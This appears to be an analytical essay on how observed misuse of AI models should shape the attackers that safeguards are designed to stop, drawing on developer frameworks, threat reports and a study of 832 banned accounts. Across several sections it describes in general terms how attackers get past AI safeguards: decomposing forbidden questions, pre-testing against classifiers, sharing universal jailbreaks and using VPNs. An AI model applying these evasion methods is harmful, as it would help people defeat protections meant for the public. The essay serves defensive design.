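# What observed misuse shows about the attackers AI safeguards should be built to stop

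## What attacker an AI safeguard is built to stop

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards meant to stop people from using the models for harm. A model that can explain how a virus enters a cell, or find a flaw in a program, is useful to doctors and engineers but could also help a terrorist or a thief. Common safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filters that block others, account monitoring, bans and identity checks. No safeguard stops everyone, so whoever builds one has to decide, openly or by default, which attacker it must stop. That attacker, described by skill, resources and persistence, is the safeguard's design target.

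Designers can choose the attacker in broadly two ways. Worst-case design assumes the strongest plausible attacker, who knows the defence and adapts to it, even if no one has ever seen such an attacker. The other approach builds for the threat actors on record, meaning the people and groups caught deliberately misusing models, with some allowance for those who escaped notice. Which is better depends a good deal on how reliable the record is, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the models: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini.

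### One classifier, three attackers

Suppose a company adds a classifier to its chatbot, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. This one screens for help with making dangerous pathogens. Suppose also that three attackers want to get past it.

A curious novice asks a forbidden question, gets a refusal, rewords it a few times and gives up after an evening. A skilled criminal planning extortion may spend weeks on it, buying a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) and opening a new account after every ban. The criminal stops when the scheme could no longer earn enough to justify the effort. A state team has paid biologists and AI specialists and no deadline. Its members split the forbidden question into forty smaller ones that a vaccine laboratory might ask, spread them over many accounts, and test them on their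 own classifier before sending any.

The same classifier might stop the novice nearly always, the criminal sometimes and the state team hardly ever, so a claim that it "works" means little unless it names the attacker. To stop the state team, the classifier would have to block the forty ordinary questions, and that would block the vaccine laboratory too. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive, and a safeguard built to stop a more capable attacker usually produces more of them.

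An attacker's skill also has two parts, knowledge of the harmful subject and the ability to jailbreak a model. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, published when it re-released its model Claude Fable 5, scores expertise in hacking separately from expertise in manipulating language models. An attacker may have only one of these skills, like a professional virologist who is hopeless at jailbreaking. But someone who is good at jailbreaking can give that attacker a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful requests.

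### The layers around the classifier

A classifier is rarely the only safeguard in practice. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for four layers. The first is access controls, which give the general public the standard safeguards but let vetted partners get looser ones, an arrangement known as trusted access. The second is a set of classifiers that check the request and the answer in real time, scoring the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The third is slower monitoring, in which a lightweight model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth responds to jailbreaks that got through by retraining the classifiers, adjusting the model's instructions or calling in human reviewers. The model itself is also trained to refuse harmful requests.

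OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a broadly similar arrangement that combines model alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a closed-off environment), blocking and monitoring.

Each layer of a safeguard can be built to stop a different attacker. The classifier sees only a single exchange, so it can aim at the novice and leave the criminal to monitoring, which can draw on weeks of conversation. A weapon might take fifty answers, so an attacker who gets one can still be stopped. No classifier is likely to stop the state team, because its every question looks innocent, and only a check on who is asking has much chance against it.

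### The attackers named in the developers' frameworks

All three companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they watch for and what they will do when a model has them. These frameworks are the closest thing to an official list of what the companies' safeguards are built to stop.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 covers only catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar scope, covering "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attackers that safeguards are built to stop differ by domain.

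| Domain | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| New biological and chemical weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | An expert |
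| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | No skill level in the threshold; professional hackers appear as an example |
| Automated AI research | Users backed by top-tier states; malicious insiders, up to the chief executive | No human attacker in the threshold |

On weapons, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses help to actors with low to medium resources, without specifying their education. Its cyber threshold refers to high-impact attacks but doesn't specify an attacker.

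A capability threshold describes the person the model would help, who may not be the person the safeguard must stop. A novice, for example, may use a jailbreak that someone else supplied. The frameworks are vague about the person the safeguard must stop. Anthropic asks for a strong case that its measures are hard to circumvent "reliably" and "sustainably". OpenAI proposes to measure red-team success against the resources spent. Neither company specifies how many hours a safeguard must withstand attack.

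For new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against a stronger attacker than the one it promises to stop. It recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own plan is to cover a wider range of requests with protections at least as strong as those it built for the novice threshold. For the novice threshold, it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation but says it cannot "make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

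The attacker a safeguard is built to stop also changes as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the biology safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to keep novices from recreating known weapons, because tests showed that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user. Anthropic can no longer rule out such help from its current models, so it launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biological research. Uncertain test results were enough to prompt this change, and Anthropic did not need to catch an expert misusing Claude first.

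In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests by the act involved. Fable 5's classifiers distinguish four categories, from prohibited to benign. For much of the risky middle, such as breaking into a system during an authorised security test, Anthropic writes that the legitimate and harmful cases differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with what permission. Observed misuse already affects this sorting to some extent. Anthropic prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, and one reason it gives is that they appear so often in real attacks.

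OpenAI's descriptions are the older ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's top level, Critical, in cybersecurity: with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had no such model when it wrote the framework and had not yet specified what safeguards one would need.

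### The case for designing for the worst

The oldest argument for assuming that attackers understand a safeguard comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures everything about the system except the key. This principle is usually shortened to "assume the enemy knows the system." Designs leak through staff, stolen equipment or patient experiment, and a leaked design is harder to replace than a key. The principle matters even more for a classifier than for a cipher. Anyone with an account can send variations of a request and see which ones get through, and a classifier has no key to keep it secure once the pattern is clear. If it works only because attackers don't understand it, it will fail once one of them makes the effort to work it out.

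Attackers also adapt, so a record of past attacks describes what people did against past defences. Most will have used the easiest method that worked, and they may not have tried anything more sophisticated simply because they didn't need to. Once a developer blocks the easy method, some of them will look for another. Only one person has to find a universal jailbreak, because it can then be shared with thousands of people who could never have found it themselves. Anthropic reasoned this way about biological weapons in May 2025. It was concerned about large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and it judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model. On this view, a developer who wants to stop novices has to build safeguards against the most skilled jailbreaker who might share a method with them.

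Some attacks would do so much harm that developers can't wait to see one before building safeguards. If a catastrophic attack has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one, so such a clean record is very weak evidence that the risk is zero rather than 2%. OpenAI's framework takes this problem into account. A risk qualifies for the closest tracking only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Such a harm has little or no history by definition, and OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

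### The case for designing for attackers on record

Real attackers run out of money, time and interest, so a safeguard can defeat them without being unbreakable. It has to make the model a worse route to their goal than the alternatives, which include search engines, textbooks, hired help and other companies' models. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. If most attackers give up after a day, a safeguard that takes a week to break can provide a great deal of protection.

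Worst-case design also requires knowledge of real attackers, because it means planning for the strongest *plausible* attacker, and designers need some way to judge which attackers are plausible. Anthropic appeals to evidence about which attackers exist when it says, in a footnote about its well-resourced team, that it has in mind the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

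False positives also do harm, and in some fields it is the same kind of harm that the safeguard exists to prevent. If a classifier stops a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw in the hospital's software, an attacker can still find it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin may catch more attackers, but it certainly turns away more defenders, some of whom will presumably switch to a less guarded model.

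Planning for imagined attackers can also lead developers to work on the wrong layer of defense. Anthropic's 2026 report describes hackers who used stolen access keys, and researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve who reached Claude through resellers. These are largely failures of access control. A developer who had never looked at real cases, and imagined a genius outwitting the classifier, might have spent the money on improving the classifier instead.

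The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a developer can treat any evidence as support for its design target. It can take observed misuse as proof that the threat is real, and a lack of observed misuse as a sign that attackers are hiding. A developer who reasons this way can raise the target but never lower it, so the burden on honest users only grows. The developer could avoid this by stating in advance what observation would justify a weaker target. Developers do sometimes lower their targets. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for its models at the time need not cover sophisticated insiders, but it based that decision on what its threat scenarios required and cited no observed attacks.

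The two arguments conflict less than they first appear to. People who design safeguards for the worst case can agree that most attackers are lazy, and people who calibrate safeguards to observed misuse can agree that lazy attackers are not the main worry in biology. They disagree about whether a sparse record of misuse means the threat is small, which depends on where the record comes from.

### Three kinds of evidence

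A threat report is a developer's published account of misuse it found and stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the process behind its reports. Detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources point to a suspicious account. Investigators work out what its owner was doing and, where they can, who the owner is. The company then bans the account and shares its findings when it considers them relevant. Such reports are the best available source on how attackers behave. They can show what an attacker wanted, how long the attacker kept trying and where the model helped, but not what share of all attackers the reported ones make up.

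Jailbreak communities are the forums, chat groups and shops where people exchange or sell ways to get past AI safeguards. Researchers who watch them can measure which jailbreaks circulate, how long they keep working and what they cost, even if the developer has noticed nothing. However, many members are hobbyists who enjoy the puzzle, and a jailbreak's popularity doesn't show how many of its users went on to do harm.

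In a red-team test, people or programs try, with permission, to get past an AI system's safeguards. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the test's definition of success. A test that counts any rude answer as a success will produce a very different rate from one that requires a complete and correct set of instructions. The rate measures what a given amount of skill and effort can achieve, but not how many people outside the test have that skill or would make that effort.

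OpenAI uses more than one of these when it lists ways to judge whether a safeguard holds: how well red teams succeed with a given level of resources, how common jailbreaks were in earlier deployments, and the results of public bounties, which reward people for reporting weaknesses.

### Five gaps between recorded and real misuse

Developers miss some misuse, and nobody can directly observe the share they notice, called the detection rate. The missed cases probably differ from the caught ones, so a developer cannot simply assume more of the same. Anthropic remarks that openly malicious actors are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones make each request look beneficial. The record of observed misuse therefore overrepresents unsophisticated attackers and is weakest on the capable ones that worst-case designers worry about.

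Displacement happens when attackers leave a well-defended model or tool for a less guarded one. Their misuse continues, but the defended company no longer records it. Anthropic found one platform for life scientists whose developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A fall in recorded misuse after a new safeguard may therefore mean that the company has protected its own model without much reducing misuse overall.

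Deterrence covers people who never try, or who give up for good, because they expect to fail or get caught. Like displaced attackers, they leave no trace, but the harm they would have done does not happen. A record that shows little misuse therefore doesn't prove that the safeguard was unnecessary. The safeguard may be the reason misuse is low, in which case removing it would bring the attackers back.

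Developers publish only some of the misuse they find. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had identified. The report is therefore a good guide to the range of what attackers attempt, but not to what is common. Anthropic also understandably withheld the institutions, countries and biological agents in the biology cases, so outsiders cannot check its judgement of how dangerous the work was.

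A company's interests affect how it describes the cases it does publish. A developer has reasons to appear vigilant and to show its safeguards working. It may also gain from portraying its models as powerful or from supporting a policy it favours. These motives can lead it to exaggerate a threat or to play it down. In the same report, Anthropic describes a researcher who planned risky bird-flu experiments with Claude's help, and concludes that its safeguards are robust enough to force such people onto its weaker models. That may well be right, but Anthropic built the safeguards, investigated the case and assessed the result itself, and no outside party had access to the conversations.

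## Threat reports from OpenAI and Google, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI started publishing threat reports in February 2024. Most of them describe people who already ran scams, propaganda campaigns or hacking operations using ChatGPT to do the same work with less effort. If attackers in general are like that, a developer could aim its safeguards at busy, moderately skilled people and worry less about brilliant ones. Google reported much the same finding in January 2025 but has since moved away from it.

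### OpenAI's reports up to October 2025

One of the first reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), dealt with campaigns that try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI had closed the accounts involved and found that its services had not significantly enlarged the campaigns' audience. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator quoted by the Los Angeles public radio outlet LAist, explained that AI helped these groups write more and translate better, but didn't help them get the result in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

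The range of cases widened in 2025. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has ten case headings. Five are influence operations, and a sixth combines influence with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Of the other four, two cover hacking, one covers a scam, and one covers a fake-employment scheme involving IT workers.

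By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than forty networks. It concluded in that month's edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers were "building AI into their existing workflows" and that it had no evidence of its models giving them new offensive capabilities. Three hacking cases supported this. A Russian-speaking developer wanted malware that steals passwords and controls other people's computers. When ChatGPT refused the direct requests, the developer asked for small pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably put them together elsewhere. A Korean-language group gave each of its accounts a single narrow job. A Chinese-language group wrote phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords, and worked on its own hacking tools. OpenAI judged this group competent but unsophisticated: its members discussed the finer points of encryption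 but protected their traffic with a key that never changed.

OpenAI describes requests like these as a "gray zone". Translating a letter or fixing a script looks the same whether a student or a thief asks for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Threat actors use us to be efficient, not make new tools* (2025) highlights the Russian-speaking developer's switch from refused requests to harmless-looking ones. OpenAI says it tries to catch people who do this by looking for patterns in an account's behaviour rather than single exchanges.

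The finding about capability is weaker than it may sound, because OpenAI looked at conversations on its own service and could not verify what the attackers did elsewhere. Measuring uplift would also require giving the same tasks to a similar group without ChatGPT, which nobody did. Speed can also be a form of uplift. If a gang is limited mainly by how many fluent English writers it can hire, a tool that removes that limit lets it reach more victims with the same trick.

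### The judgement in 2026

OpenAI still holds its earlier view about scams and influence operations. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes attackers who combine AI with websites, advertisements and fake social media accounts. One network, very likely in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models played a flirtatious receptionist, and human workers using ChatGPT then pressed the men for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, and it attributes much of the engagement to targeted advertising. The scammers did not take great care to hide, and in a few cases users told ChatGPT that they were scam workers, for instance by asking for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer".

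In August OpenAI also acted against scam centres in the Cambodian city of Poipet, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported. Their schemes were romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, all older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published the same month, described a sham research institute that claimed to be in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* offers some outside confirmation. It reported that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

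OpenAI's February 2026 report has no case under the "cyber operation" label that the company used in 2025, and OpenAI's reports from June, August and October concern influence campaigns and scams. The finding that attackers gained no new offensive capability is therefore based on cases from 2025 or earlier.

### The Chinese operator who came back

The most detailed view of an attacker in these reports comes from one ChatGPT account, whose user OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a programme of harassment and propaganda against critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

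In mid-October 2025, after Sanae Takaichi criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit her. Takaichi became Japan's prime minister that year. The six-part plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing Takaichi of far-right sympathies and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it.

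At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. It had kept five of its six themes, dropping only Inner Mongolia, and had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI does not know what replaced ChatGPT. According to another of the user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI found memes and videos from the campaign online, and they did not appear to come from its models.

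Hardly anyone saw the campaign's material. By late November no video on its YouTube channel had more than four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. Posts on X typically drew no reaction. OpenAI probably missed some of the material, because the user wrote that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The wider programme did little better. In one update the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

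Public reach is a poor measure of some of the other harm, though. The user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that material like the obituary was spreading. Such tactics need to reach only the person they target. According to the user's reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up, which OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove.

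The model refused as intended, but the refusal made no visible difference to the campaign. It may have delayed the operation by two weeks, or not at all. The refused work seems to have moved to another model, and OpenAI could see this only because the operator came back to have the paperwork edited. A model that refused more stubbornly would not have stopped the campaign, since it had already refused. OpenAI learned nearly everything it did from the harmless-looking editing work, which a stricter filter might have driven to another model as well.

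### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

On October 8, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two more influence campaigns. The first campaign's operators, in Russia, mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. However, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) mentions requests for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The operators also ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them.

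The campaign's farthest-reaching hoax began in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that people who profess support for Bandera be banned from entry. The news coverage and the politician's response are public, but the evidence for the impersonation is mainly the operators' own account, and OpenAI, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, warned that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

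The Iranian campaign relied more on ChatGPT's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran war and write pitches to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Antoniuk dates the first and last known articles to July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign lasted about fifteen months and was still running around the time OpenAI exposed it. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies.

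Neither Antoniuk nor NPR mentions any request that ChatGPT refused, which is not very surprising, since most of the work was memos and copy-editing. The only safeguard the operators clearly had to get past was OpenAI's block on access from Russia, which they evaded with a VPN, ordinary software that disguises a user's location. The Iranian group also used VPNs. OpenAI banned both sets of accounts and shared what it knew with the authorities, but the press reports do not cover what happened to the operators after that.

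OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A campaign confined to one platform, with no sign of spreading beyond its own accounts, gets a 1. The Russian campaign got OpenAI's first 5 because a politician responded in public. The ratings from June to October 2026 also include a Chinese campaign described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

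| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on US data centres and tariffs, June | Short comments and images | 1 |
| Russian sham institute "in Israel", August | Promotional social media posts | Low 3 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America, October | Reports to a superior | 5 |
| Iranian articles, October | Polishing articles, pitching editors | 4 |
| Iranian comments, October | Batches of short comments | 2 |

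Five ratings by one company are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that campaigns with more AI-written material reach larger audiences. The campaign that spread furthest used ChatGPT mostly for office tasks. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a firm that studies online manipulation, likewise found that some AI-enabled campaigns mass-produce poor material and get minimal engagement.

OpenAI, in a passage quoted by Antoniuk, concluded that both October campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, agreed about the Russians, who he thought were looking for a shortcut, but disagreed about the Iranians. He told NPR that AI had helped them write English convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few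 years ago. If Linvill is right, better writing also gave the Iranians some of the distribution that Nimmo thought AI could not supply.

### Google's reports, from productivity to malware

Google's evidence is partly different from OpenAI's, because the Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers across the internet as well as misuse of Gemini. The group also draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins for clients. It can therefore find an attacker's tools on a victim's network even if the attacker never opened a Gemini account.

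Google's first report on the misuse of Gemini came out in January 2025. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later summarized its finding that attackers had until then used Gemini mostly for productivity gains. OpenAI was still finding something similar in October.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a change in November 2025. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that adversaries were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", including programs that change their behaviour while they run. A summary published the same day (Google, 2025) was more cautious and described the attackers as "experimenting". It named state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China among those who had tried to misuse AI, for tasks ranging from researching targets and writing phishing messages to getting stolen data out.

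Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, so security software can learn to recognise them. Some new malware requests fresh code from a language model while it is running, which makes it harder to recognise. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reported that some malware families called Gemini directly. Every such call goes through Google, which can inspect it and close the account behind it. Attackers can avoid this by using a model on a private server, where no developer monitors them.

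The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covered the last quarter of 2025, was more like earlier reports and described productivity gains in researching targets, social engineering and malware development. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* lists coding and research into publicly known software flaws among the tasks for which state groups used AI. Google (2026) had not seen state-linked groups attack frontier models directly, but it had stopped frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models, a form of illicit distillation.

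The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers moving from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale application" of them. It also reports that Google had, for the first time, identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker has a fix) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

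The words "believed" and "may have" are important qualifications, because investigators usually have to infer from the code that a model helped write it, and nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. Google also sells security services, which gives it a commercial reason to describe a growing threat. Still, one such exploit is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only helps attackers write phishing emails faster.

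### What "old methods, faster" describes

The pattern comes partly from how the attackers are organised. Many of the people in these reports work for organisations with managers, departments and paperwork. The Chinese user claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on influence operations, and the Cambodian dating scam tracked performance across its "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team" departments. An organisation like that already has methods and trained staff, so it tends to use a new tool for the same tasks any office would. For propaganda, the hard part is still finding an audience. In another case from February 2026, OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it attributed the difference largely to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A more capable model wouldn't make finding an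 audience much easier, although the Iranian articles suggest it could help a little.

For hacking, the models themselves probably explain more of the pattern. OpenAI's October 2025 finding was about models that were less useful to a skilled hacker and refused openly malicious requests. Within a year, the company had announced Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The fact that attackers got nothing new from the earlier models is very little evidence of what they would do with Astra. Google's change of tone between January 2025 and May 2026 fits this explanation, as does Anthropic's contrary reading of its own cases in 2026. But Google's wider view of hacked networks could explain some of its disagreement with OpenAI, so the two series of reports don't give a clean before-and-after comparison.

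OpenAI doesn't choose which cases to publish only by how much harm they did. Its June 2026 report covers two groups of accounts, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, while the other criticised US technology policy and had links to false claims that ChatGPT user data had leaked. The campaign got a full report even though it received the lowest possible rating and reached almost nobody. OpenAI argued that it mattered because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against American AI. That may be true, but the campaign also targeted OpenAI's own business.

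Attackers who use old methods are also more likely to be detected. The Chinese operator pasted internal reports into ChatGPT, and the Russian-speaking malware developer's activity turned up in a criminal channel on Telegram. OpenAI noted that the August campaign's use of AI for a supporting task had helped to expose the rest of the campaign. Attackers who use ChatGPT for office work are easy to recognise as part of an established operation. Someone who uses a model for one unusual technical problem, without saying why, leaves much less evidence.

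This reading seems fairly well supported for propaganda and scams, where the main lesson for designers is that monitoring accounts matters more than making refusals harder to break. It is a bad basis for choosing a weaker design target in cybersecurity, because the evidence there is more than a year old and models have changed more than attackers have since then.

### Cases without totals

OpenAI reported forty-odd networks over twenty months, or about two a month. Bot Mutiny reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. These counts of what OpenAI published don't show how many accounts it banned, how long each network ran before anyone noticed, or how often a refusal made someone give up. Google's February 2026 summary mentions disabling accounts but gives no number.

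OpenAI gave one hint about scale in October 2025, when it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also said that people use ChatGPT to spot and avoid scams millions of times a month. If OpenAI counted uses in roughly the same way for both statements, scammers were using ChatGPT at least hundreds of thousands of times a month. That could mean a few dozen gangs or many thousands of individuals, because a single network can send a great many messages. OpenAI must have figures behind its estimate, but it hasn't published them, and without them readers can't tell whether the forty networks were most of the organised misuse on ChatGPT or a small part of it.

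## 832 Claude accounts banned for cyber misuse

OpenAI and Google mostly describe attackers one case at a time, while Anthropic has published something closer to a dataset. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score, which let them check whether the more skilled attackers are also the more dangerous ones, a question that single cases can't settle. The link was weak, which is a problem for any developer that defines the attackers its safeguards should stop mainly by skill.

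### How an account got into the study

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done, picked out the actions, and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", which are broad aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and many techniques for achieving each one. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions across the 832 accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

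The 832 accounts are only those Anthropic banned for hacking that had enough detail for the researchers to map. The researchers don't give the total number banned for hacking. Anthropic's figures for bans of every kind, including those for breaking its rules on supported countries, give some sense of scale. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those bans involved hacking.

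Because the study required enough detail, it was more likely to include someone who worked with Claude for weeks than someone who asked for one malicious script and left, who would give the researchers little to map. Like other records of caught attackers, it also misses those who were not caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do, since they may deliberately use other models.

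Another problem is that the researchers treat each account as one "actor", but one attacker can have several accounts. The Korean-language group that OpenAI caught in 2025 gave each of its accounts a single narrow job. In a dataset like this one, such a group could appear as a handful of unimpressive individuals.

### How the risk score works

The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
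|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how much the interface lets the user automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here means what the model contributes, not a weakness in the victim's computers. Much of the scoring is automated. Claude grades each account's technical skill from its prompts and use of tools, while Anthropic's safety classifiers and the investigators' assessment both contribute to the impact score.

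Security specialists traditionally estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of them is zero, the product is zero, which makes sense for predicting attacks because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and multiplying would hide some that do. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user playing with a coding tool accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give this user a score of zero for lack of harmful intent, even though the model has produced something dangerous. Another example is an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim yet, whom Anthropic would prefer to notice before there is one.

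The researchers acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also gives the same total to quite different situations. For example, an account with 35 points for threat, 15 for the model's contribution and none for impact would score 50, as would one with 20, 20 and 10. The first belongs to a determined and capable attacker with no visible effect on anyone, and the second to a middling attacker who may have hurt somebody. A developer choosing a design target would want to tell them apart, so the total is better suited to sorting a queue of cases than to estimating harm.

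### What the accounts used Claude for

Most of the recorded activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, including malware in 560 cases. Claude was also used by 64.7% of the accounts to disguise malicious files and by about 55% to weaken or switch off security software. Overall, 84.4% of the accounts used it to try to avoid detection in some way.

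Work inside a victim's network was much rarer. Fifty-four accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for "lateral movement" (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network). These accounts had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement distinguished high scorers better than any other technique did. Part of that link may come from the scoring itself, since Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the most heavily weighted activities. Still, it is reasonable to worry more about someone already inside a hospital's network than about someone writing malware that may never work.

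The figures cover what people used Claude for, but not how often Claude refused. So a developer can't use them to work out how many of the 832 accounts a given safeguard would have stopped, or how long each attacker would have kept trying.

### Why skill was a poor guide to risk

Skill is part of the score, so comparing it with the full score would partly compare skill with itself. The researchers instead removed skill from the score and compared it with the remainder, finding a correlation of r = 0.28.

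A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship. The square of the correlation, here about 8%, is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped curves, then for two accounts picked at random, the more skilled attacker has the higher remaining score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

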